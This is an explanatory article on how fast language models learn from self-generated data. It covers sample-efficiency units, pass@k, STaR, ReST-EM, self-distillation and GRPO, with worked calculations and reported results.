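# How fast AI models learn new skills from data they generate themselves

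## What training on self-generated data is and how its speed is measured

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets most of its ability from text that people wrote, but developers can also train it further on text it generates itself, such as solutions to problems, corrections of its earlier mistakes, study notes on a document, or exercises it made up. Laboratories now use such training routinely, especially for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the results. It is hard to say how fast a model learns this way because researchers measure the amount of training in half a dozen units, and the same run can seem quick in one and very slow in another.

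### Tokens, weights and kinds of training

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may split into three tokens. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the software compares the model's predictions with a target and changes each weight slightly to make the target more likely. One round of these changes is called a weight update. The researcher sets the learning rate, which controls how large the changes are.

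Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Today's leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study of cheaper training methods by the AI company Thinking Machines. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert gave a large base model the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

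Fine-tuning is any training a model receives after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers, token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *LoRA*, trains far fewer numbers. A model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the model uses W + BA and training changes only B and A. B starts at zero, so the model behaves as before until the first update. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, one of these large matrices has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights. At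 rank 4, meaning B has four columns and A has four rows, the two thin matrices hold about 98,000 numbers in total. For GPT-3 as a whole, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000.

In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights. The model picks up a task from instructions or worked examples in the prompt, the text it reads before it answers. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 with no example, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning for a single task then took thousands of examples or more. The model doesn't retain what it picked up once the prompt is gone. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one seen in pretraining. They also thought that testing with one example or none gave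 the fairest comparison with people, who often get no more than that when given a task.

### The training loop and where outside information enters

In training on self-generated data, a model generates outputs, a filter selects which to keep or a scorer assigns rewards, and an update changes the weights. The updated model then generates the next batch. *DUET* (2026), a paper on how to use a limited number of tokens, describes this cycle for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the score. At each step, the trainer draws a batch of problems, has the current model produce several rollouts for each (complete attempts, from the first token of reasoning to the final answer), scores them and updates the weights. This training is on-policy because the attempts come from the model in its current state. Other methods collect a large stock of attempts,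 fine-tune on the good ones, and repeat the cycle only a few times.

Whatever judges the attempts is the verifier. It may be an answer key, a test program, a proof checker, a second model or the model itself, and these differ a good deal in how far one can trust them. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, put proof checkers at the top, since a sound checker never accepts a false proof. Test programs come next, because code can pass every test and still be wrong. Below them stand models that act as judges, and at the bottom the model's own confidence in its answer. (The survey keeps the word "verifier" for checkers with guarantees and calls the others judges; the wider sense is the more convenient one here, since the loop has the same shape in every case.)

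"Self-generated" describes only the text that the model trains on. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, count a system as self-improving even when it relies on teacher models or outside verifiers, as long as the loop runs without people in it. In a typical mathematics run, people supply the problems and one correct final answer to each, and the model writes all the working. Marking each attempt right or wrong against those answers gives the model very little information, but that information comes from outside. In programming, test programs replace the answer key by running the model's code and checking its outputs. When a model writes study notes on a document, the new information comes from the document, and there may be no verifier.

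Some systems go further and have the model invent its own problems while a code interpreter works out the answers. The interpreter's results are then the only outside information that enters during training. The loop is fully closed only if the model writes, attempts and marks the problems itself, for instance by treating its most frequent answer as correct. A closed loop cannot add a fact that the model lacked, but the model may still improve where it judges answers better than it produces them, which researchers call the generation-verification gap. On Chen, Wang and Qu's reading of the literature, nobody has yet established how little outside information a loop needs to keep improving.

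### What counts as a sample

A learner is more sample-efficient the less data it needs to reach a fixed score. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) calls this data efficiency and measures it as the number of labelled examples a model needs to reach a desired level on a task. The unit of data is clear for labelled examples but not for a model that practises on its own attempts. A small worked example shows how much the result depends on the unit chosen.

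Suppose a model trains on 1,000 problems. It goes through the set five times, and on each pass it writes 16 rollouts of 2,000 tokens for every problem.

| Unit | Count | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct problems | 1,000 | The size of the problem set |
| Rollouts | 80,000 | 1,000 × 16 × 5 |
| Generated tokens | 160 million | 80,000 × 2,000 |
| Weight updates | About 310 | 5,000 visits to a problem, 16 problems per update |
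| Computing | About 5 × 10¹⁸ multiply-and-add operations | A model with 8 billion weights, full fine-tuning |
| Elapsed time | Hours to days | Depends on the number and type of chips |

A person who works through the same 1,000 problems once has learned from as many problems as the model, but the model has made 80 times as many attempts. A comparison between people and models can therefore favor either one, depending on which count the author reports.

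The number of updates depends partly on how many problems one chooses to include in each. The table's 16 problems per update follow *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), which uses eight attempts per problem, or 128 per update. With 32 problems per update, the example would need only about 156 updates on the same data. Real runs can be far larger. Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, or about 320,000 attempts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, was trained for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

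Computing takes a little more explanation. To write one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. Learning from that token costs three times as much, because the training software has to run the model forward and then work backward to find how each weight should change. In the example, then, the model spends about a quarter of its computing on writing and the rest on learning. Thinking Machines calculate that LoRA needs slightly more than two-thirds of the computing of full fine-tuning in the learning part, which would bring the total down by about a quarter. (These sums leave out the extra work that very long texts require.)

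Different measures of training speed don't always change together. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) points out that the compute needed for RLVR grows with the length of each rollout as well as the number of rollouts, so a model that learns to write longer answers takes more compute to train even if it makes the same number of attempts. Elapsed time can also change independently of the other measures. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), one method took about one and a half times as long to train as GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem. It took longer because the model had to pick out a step in its first set of attempts before it could begin the second set.

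Published totals also differ in what they include. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) allows every method the same number of generated tokens, including those in discarded samples. This is stricter than counting only the text used to update the weights. *HeaPA* (2026) measures how much computing each method needs to first reach the final score of an ordinary GRPO run. This is sample efficiency in the strict sense, with computing as the unit, but the paper lists the work of an outside teacher model separately, at about 13% of the main training time.

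Some authors use "sample efficiency" for a different quantity. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) defines it as the percentage of a method's full improvement that remains when the training set is smaller. A method that produces the same small improvement with all the data and with a tenth of it would score 100%. Two papers can therefore both report high sample efficiency even though their figures can't be compared as measures of speed.

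### One attempt or many

The score in the ratio can be measured as pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt, or pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three programming problems that OpenAI's model Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. On a test of these three problems, pass@1 would be their average, about 36%. If p is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. That gives nearly 100%, 84% and 5%, so pass@10 is about 63%. With 100 attempts, the chance of solving the hardest problem rises to 39% and pass@100 is about 80%, even though the model hasn't changed.

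In practice nobody knows p. Researchers generate n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts would contain a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With four attempts, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs and three of them include the correct attempt, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate of one in four into the simpler formula gives 44%. Chen, Tworek and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

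On the full test of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and 70.2% with 100. Achieving the higher rate in practice requires a way to pick out a correct attempt from the hundred, which here was a set of test programs. A user without such tests would get a rate closer to the lower one. This matters for training because a rise in pass@1 may mean only that the model now reliably solves problems it used to solve occasionally.

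### Why the same method can look fast or slow

The starting model is the most obvious influence on learning speed. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so, as *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* notes, a group of attempts that are all correct or all wrong produces no update. A model that never succeeds may learn nothing from 80,000 rollouts, while one that succeeds half the time learns something from nearly every group. A quick gain may also be partly a recovery of what the model had learned in earlier training. Thinking Machines ran some of their experiments on a Llama model because the pretraining of the popular Qwen models included material that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has taught.

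The learning rate can distort a comparison just as badly. If it is too high, the updates overshoot, and if it is too low, learning stalls. Thinking Machines found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and perhaps fifteen times in short runs. Using a single rate for both would therefore make one of them appear to learn more slowly than it can. The ratio depends on the setup, though. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a common setup in which the two best rates are the same. It is safer to tune the rate separately for each method, as Thinking Machines did.

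Measured speed also depends on which task is tested. Je and Raffel fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model on 30 different tasks, with between 50 and 5,000 examples of each. Accuracy on some tasks rose with as few as 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed until the training set passed a certain size, and then it jumped. The choice of target score therefore matters too, because reaching a target just above such a jump can take thousands more examples than reaching one just below it. Je and Raffel avoid choosing a target by averaging the score over all training-set sizes up to 5,000, on a scale where 0 is the untrained score and 1 is the best attainable, but the average still depends on the maximum size they choose.

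The randomness of the model's writing during the test also affects its score. Researchers control this randomness with a setting called temperature, and higher temperatures give more varied attempts. For one small version of Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A researcher who tests at different temperatures before and after training can therefore record a gain or loss that the training didn't cause.

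## Fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers

The simplest way to train a model on its own work is to have it attempt a set of problems, keep the attempts that reach the right answer, and fine-tune it on those as if a person had written them. The improved model then attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats. The trainer discards failed attempts, so the model learns nothing from problems it never solves.

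### STaR and ReST-EM

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave the method its best-known early form. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and put about ten worked examples in the prompt so that it would reason in steps before answering. GPT-J made one attempt at each problem per round. Zelikman and colleagues kept the attempts with the right final answer and fine-tuned on them, starting each round from the original GPT-J to limit overfitting, in which a model learns its training problems without getting better at new ones. They point out that this is a rough form of reinforcement learning. A correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so wrong attempts drop out of the update. (GRPO also uses the wrong ones, by making them less likely.)

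For problems that GPT-J got wrong, STaR adds a step called rationalization, in which the model is shown the right answer and asked for reasoning that leads to it. One example in the prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, marks "grocery cart" as correct, and explains that the answer must be a place that holds groceries before checkout. The training data leaves out the marked answer, so the model learns to produce such reasoning without the hint.

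Hints helped more on some tasks than on others. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% before training, 68.8% after STaR without hints and 72.5% with them. With hints, the model could learn from 87% of the 9,741 training questions, up from about 70%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the score rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds without hints, and ten more rounds with hints raised it only to 10.7%. On addition, with 10,000 sums per round, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round with hints. Overall accuracy on sums of up to five digits reached 89.5% after 16 rounds.

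Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, dropped the hints and sampled many attempts instead. Their method, ReST-EM, had Google's PaLM 2 models make 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset (about 240,000 attempts per round) and 64 at each of 2,342 programming problems from the APPS dataset (about 150,000). In early trials, they had found that hints produced many solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues had reported the same problem with sampling more varied attempts. Both methods check only the final result, and a model that guesses on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time.

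### Why the starting success rate matters

As with pass@k, a model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has this chance of producing at least one correct answer to train on in n independent attempts:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 attempts, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is about 56% when p, the probability that a single attempt is correct, is 0.05, and under 2% when p is 0.001. The average number of correct answers is 16p. The table applies these calculations to a problem set with equal numbers of problems at four levels of difficulty.

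| p | Chance of at least one correct answer | Average number of correct answers | Share of training data if all are kept | Share if one per problem is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Nearly 100% | 14.4 | 62% | 39% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 8 | 34% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 56% | 0.8 | 3% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 0.016 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

If the trainer keeps every correct answer, about 96% of the training data comes from problems the model already solves at least half the time. Limiting the number of answers per problem reduces this imbalance, and Singh and colleagues kept at most ten. But a limit doesn't add correct answers for problems the model failed on every attempt. If the model's chance of solving a problem is 0.001 per attempt, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to get one correct answer, and going from 16 attempts to 32 only raises the chance of getting at least one from 1.6% to 3.2%.

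The experiments fit this calculation. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of their 7,500 mathematics problems. The model improved most on problems it had solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues could not get GPT-2, an older and weaker model than GPT-J, to start learning even addition. Without hints, GPT-J generally did badly on sums of a given length until it could do sums one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, because the hints gave it training examples for sums it could not yet do.

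Success on rarely solved problems also improves little when those problems appear only in the test. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of STaR on Qwen3-8B, a far stronger model than GPT-J, with 256 problems per round. The first round yielded 220 usable solutions. The test had 60 competition problems, including 22 that the model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts before this training. STaR measurably raised the success rate on two of those 22, whereas fine-tuning on a larger model's solutions raised it on eight to eleven, depending on the run. Across all 60 problems, STaR raised accuracy from 17.7% to 19.5%.

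STaR also made the model worse at some problems. On a separate set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved them only some of the time, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but the model began to fail most of the time on 106 problems it had usually solved before. When Xu and colleagues retested a copy without STaR training in the same way, chance alone produced about eight such losses.

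### How much each round adds

*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the same amount of training data in every round, so that later gains could not come from having more of it. In each round, the model writes ten solutions to every GSM8K training problem, about 75,000 in total. The method removes the wrong ones, keeps at most one solution per problem, and fine-tunes the model on 2,000 of these chosen at random. Each round continues from the latest model and uses only new solutions. The table gives pass@1 after each round for two of Google's Gemma models, on GSM8K and on CodeContests, a harder test made up of programming problems. The last row comes from a game-writing experiment described below.

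| Model and test | Self-written examples per round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, GSM8K | 2,000 | 41.9% | 52.5% | 56.0% | 56.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, GSM8K | 2,000 | 66.4% | 81.1% | 82.3% | 82.4% | – |
| Gemma2-2B, CodeContests | 1,000 | 0.90% | 0.84% | 1.00% | 1.10% | 1.14% |
| Gemma2-9B, CodeContests | 1,000 | 5.1% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | – |
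| Qwen3-14B, game projects | 67, 123, 186 | 8.8% | 13.6% | 30.9% | 42.2% | – |

On GSM8K, the smaller Gemma model made two-thirds of its total gain in the first round and levelled off after the second, while the larger one levelled off after the first. The last gain of 0.7 points is three or four questions on a 500-question test. Some of the early jump may come from better formatting, since Costello and colleagues marked an answer wrong if its format differed from the key. The smaller model's pass@20 rose from 76.0% to 83.0% in the first round and stayed there, so the later rounds mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

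Checking the answers accounts for most of the first-round gain. When Costello and colleagues trained the smaller model on 2,000 unchecked solutions, it reached only 45.1%, and pass@20 fell to 71.6%. The drop in pass@20 reflects a mild loss of variety, which can become model collapse over many rounds. The model did hardly better when trained on 2,000 human-written solutions, reaching 45.5%. Singh and colleagues also found that a model learned more from its own correct solutions than from human ones, even with one solution per problem for both. They suspect this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway.

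Several rounds work better than one large one, but later rounds can add little or even lower the score. The smaller Gemma model reached 57.6% in four rounds, compared with 54.8% in a single round on 4,000 examples and 51.6% in a single round on 6,000. In ReST-EM, the largest PaLM 2 model scored 41.0% on mathematics after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after one round with three times as many attempts. Most of the improvement over the three rounds came in the first. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while the score on the training problems kept rising, which Singh and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small problem set.

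Gains don't always shrink from the start. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, had Qwen3-14B write small video games from one-paragraph descriptions and kept a project only if a game engine could launch it without errors. They first trained the model on 111 reference projects, then ran three rounds with eight attempts per description, adding the model's working projects to the references each time. On types of game it had never trained on, the model's score rose most in the second round and by another 11 points in the third.

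The formula helps explain the difference. Before the first round, 8.2% of the model's attempts at the training games launched. If every game had been equally hard, eight attempts at each would have produced a working project for about 55 of the 111 games. The actual number was 48, probably because some games were much easier than others. As the model improved, the number of games with a working project rose to 77 and then 101, so each round added games the model had never learned from. Gemma2-2B had less to gain this way on GSM8K, where it could already solve most problems at least once in ten or twenty attempts. The game-writing model was also running out of new games by the third round.

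Zhou and colleagues measured how much a poor verifier reduces the gains from training. When they accepted any project that the engine could open, even if it had errors, 81% of the training projects were broken and the first-round gain disappeared. In a second experiment, on APPS, they trained Qwen3-4B on 1,300 solutions and varied how many were correct. The gain was nearly proportional to the share of correct solutions: 7.4 points when all were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. Discarding three-quarters of the correct attempts made no measurable difference as long as enough remained to fill the training set. A verifier that rejects some good work therefore does much less harm than one that accepts bad work.

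### Training on unchecked answers

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) reported large gains from fine-tuning a model on its own answers without checking whether they were correct, which is surprising given the results above. The team, at Apple, had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive-programming problems. They removed only blank responses and one-line stubs, never ran the code, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. On LiveCodeBench v6, a test of 131 programming problems from early 2025, Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from 42.4% to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. One round of Think, Prune, Train uses over seven times as many attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran only one round, so their results do not show where further gains would level off.

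Fine-tuning moves a model's probabilities toward the frequencies in its training data. If the data are plain samples from the same model, the frequencies already match, so fine-tuning does not change the model on average. Removing wrong answers changes the frequencies. Zhang and colleagues instead change them by adjusting two sampling settings.

At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues set T to 1.6, kept the 20 most likely tokens, and from those kept only the top ones needed to reach a combined probability of 80%.

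The effect depends on the point in the program. Zhang and colleagues call a point a lock if usually only one continuation is right, as after "if n ==", and a fork if several may work, as at the start of a function, where the model could write a loop or a recursive call. If three tokens at a lock have probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, a temperature of 1.6 changes these to about 87%, 8% and 5%, and truncation then removes the last two, leaving the first with 100%. At a fork with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, the same settings remove the third token and give the other two about 58% and 42%. A model trained on such samples makes fewer mistakes at locks while still producing different continuations at forks.

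On this account, the model could already write better programs, but stray tokens often prevented it from doing so. The gains in variety fit this explanation, since pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%, a larger increase than in pass@1. Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original model could do as well with a better temperature at test time. The best temperature they found gave a pass@1 of 43.5%, nearly 12 points below the fine-tuned model. A single temperature applies to every token, so lowering it to protect the locks also removes useful variety at the forks.

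The paper's most surprising experiment used a temperature of 2.0 and no truncation. About 62% of the resulting training samples contained no usable code, and some turned into a jumble of languages partway through. The model trained on them still reached 48.1%. That figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, chosen using the test problems themselves, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model. Correct programs clearly seem not to be the main source of the gain. The result is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper's explanation. By its mathematics, a model that perfectly imitated untruncated samples would behave like the original at a higher temperature, so changing the temperature at test time should work just as well. Something about the imperfect imitation probably matters too.

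The method can make smaller models worse at tasks other than competitive programming. The two 30-billion-weight models stayed within about two points of their old scores on most tests of such tasks, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell commands. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on a mathematics competition because it often wrote a block of code when the answer should have been a number.

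Independent evidence on Simple Self-Distillation is still thin and mixed. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) used it as a comparison method with a model of half a billion weights. It did poorly on one set of programming tasks and brought almost no improvement on another. The model's size may be the reason, as Apple's smallest had 4 billion weights. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) includes a version for coding agents, but it is not much of a test of the method because it samples at a temperature of 1 without top-p truncation, which leaves out the changes that Zhang and colleagues credit for the gains. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that gains from self-distillation with extra information, such as the correct answer, often fail to carry over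 to new problems, but that is a different method.

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) returns to selecting solutions without an answer key. The model writes several solutions to each problem, judges them itself in several stages, and trains only on those it accepts. Qwen3 models trained this way improved in mathematics, science and programming, but the model sometimes accepts wrong solutions, and training on them can reinforce its mistakes.

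## Reinforcement learning from right-or-wrong marks

STaR and ReST-EM learn only from attempts that reach the right answer, whereas Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) also learns from failed attempts. GRPO needs only a mark from the verifier for each attempt, but such a simple signal limits how fast a model can learn.

### How GRPO turns marks into updates

The current model writes a group of G attempts at the same problem. A verifier gives each attempt a mark r, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

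Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's marks) / (standard deviation of the group's marks)

Suppose the model makes four attempts and only the first is right, so the marks are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are, is 0.433. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong attempt gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If three of the four had been right, each correct attempt would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. An attempt therefore has more influence when its result, right or wrong, is rare among the attempts.

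The training software raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage. All the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so training on a correct solution that includes a false step also makes that step more likely.

Most versions of GRPO also limit how much the model can change at once, which researchers call clipping. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28 times a token's old probability. A token that started at 10% gets no further push upward once it reaches 12.8%. Some versions add a penalty for drifting from the original model, or a bonus for varied output.

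### When a whole group gets the same mark

The marks in a group that is all right or all wrong don't change the weights, because each mark equals the mean and every advantage is zero. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of a mixed group, with at least one success and one failure, is:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

| Success rate per attempt | Mixed groups of 4 | Mixed groups of 8 | Mixed groups of 16 |
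|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Unlike STaR, GRPO ignores problems that the model has mastered, but the model still spends computing on attempting them.

The waste can be large enough to stop a model from becoming more accurate. In *SCOPD* (2026), Jeddi, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-weight model that answers questions about images, with four attempts per question and 16 attempts per update. About 55% of the groups were all correct and only about 35% were mixed. After 2,500 updates, or 40,000 attempts, accuracy on the training questions was still about 76%. Only the share of answers in the required format improved, from 84.8% to 89.2%. The run took about 30 hours on four GPUs, the chips that do most AI training.

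The formula overestimates the share of mixed groups in this run. If every question had been equally hard, an accuracy of 76% would have made about 66% of the groups mixed, nearly twice the actual share. But the model got some questions right almost every time and others almost never, so many questions had success rates outside the useful range even though the average was within it.

A popular remedy, from an algorithm called DAPO, is to throw away groups with identical marks and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This makes each update more informative, but generating the discarded attempts still uses tokens. If the model succeeds 90% of the time on every problem, it writes about 186 attempts on average to fill a batch with 16 mixed groups of four, and trains on only 64 of them. Larger groups and harder problems also help, but Jeddi and colleagues point out that each update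 then takes more compute.

### How much information a mark carries

Even a mark that leads to an update carries little information. In information theory, a bit is what one learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in one mark is at most:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A right-or-wrong mark provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model's probability of answering correctly, p, is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 0.08 bits when p is 0.01. The average is so low at 0.01 because almost every attempt fails, and a failure that was almost certain in advance provides very little information.

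The philosopher Toby Ord compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model finds out the correct next token at every position, which Ord estimates is worth about 3 bits for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single bit, and an agent on a long software task may write a million. On these figures, pretraining supplies 30,000 times as much information per token as training on long reasoning and 3 million times as much as training on long agent tasks. (Ord's own summary, which also covers shorter attempts, is a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.)

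The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar calculation in an essay on bits per sample, and readers corrected parts of it. Patel had counted the rarity of correct attempts as an extra handicap, but a reader pointed out that H(p) already includes it. Patel replied that the remaining problem at low success rates is noise, because an update depends heavily on whether the batch contains a correct attempt.

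Other readers objected to comparing the two kinds of training at a single value of p, and gave an example. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible answers. Being told the right answer gives it 1.49 bits of information on average. If it instead picks an answer according to those probabilities and learns only whether it was right, it gets 0.91 bits on average. Imitation is therefore at least as informative per answer, even when the model is usually right. With only two possible answers, the difference disappears because learning that one is wrong shows that the other is right.

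These calculations set an upper limit on the information a model receives but don't measure the skill it gains, as Ord also points out. A model may fail to absorb what it receives, and much of what it could absorb in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a careless comment on a web forum. Whether an attempt succeeded, however, is nearly always relevant to the task. Partial credit could raise the limit above one bit, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

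Thinking Machines tested the idea by restricting how much a model could store. They reasoned that if each attempt supplies about one bit, their 320,000 attempts at mathematics problems supplied at most 320,000 bits. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would supply that much in about 107,000 tokens, the length of a novel. LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible, trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-weight model, which should be more than enough to store that many bits. In their experiments, rank 1 learned as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, but low ranks fell behind in supervised fine-tuning on large datasets.

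The result supports the claim that reinforcement learning transfers little information, but it also shows that a little can be enough to raise scores a lot. Choosing one of 1,000 ways of working takes only about 10 bits, so a model that already uses the best one occasionally may need very little feedback to use it consistently. Learning the contents of an unfamiliar textbook from marks alone would take far more feedback. This is consistent with Ord's prediction that reinforcement learning can give a model great depth in the tasks it practises but will bring less of the broad, unplanned improvement that came from pretraining.

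### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to one problem. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per batch.

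Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

The first run used about a thousandth as many problems as the run on the larger set, but it needed more attempts. Both runs used 1,024 attempts per batch. The larger-set run reached its best average after 1,560 batches, while the single-problem run took 2,000, or about 2 million attempts, which would be slow learning for a person. Each batch also produced eight weight updates, so training on the single problem changed the model's weights about 16,000 times.

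Finding the problem also took computing, because Wang and colleagues first trained the model on the full set for 500 batches and ranked the problems by how much its accuracy on each one varied. The ranking didn't matter very much. Of the 14 problems they tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer in the key and one was too hard for the model.

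The starting model mattered more. The table gives five models' average scores across the six tests. The single problem here is an algebra exercise about wind pressure on a sail.

| Model | Before training | After one problem | After 1,209 problems | Share of the larger gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
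| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on the full set only for the two Qwen2.5-Math models. Extra mathematical pretraining doesn't guarantee this result, since the DeepSeek model was built on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and didn't show it. The Llama model gained little from either kind of training.

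Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B could also nearly solve the sail problem before training. It usually got every step right except the last, a cube root. It gave the answer key's 12.8 in 6.3% of attempts and the more accurate 12.7 in 57.8%. At a success rate of 6.3%, about 41% of groups of eight attempts include both answers marked right and answers marked wrong, so GRPO had many groups to learn from.

The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before batch 100. Its attempts were then getting nearly identical marks, which should have almost stopped the learning, but the average test score rose another 3.4 points by batch 1,540. Much of this later gain seems to come from the bonus for varied output, which keeps changing the weights even when the marks no longer do. Without the bonus, scores improved little after batch 150. Late in the run, the model's solutions to the sail problem became a jumble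 of languages that still contained the correct calculation, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

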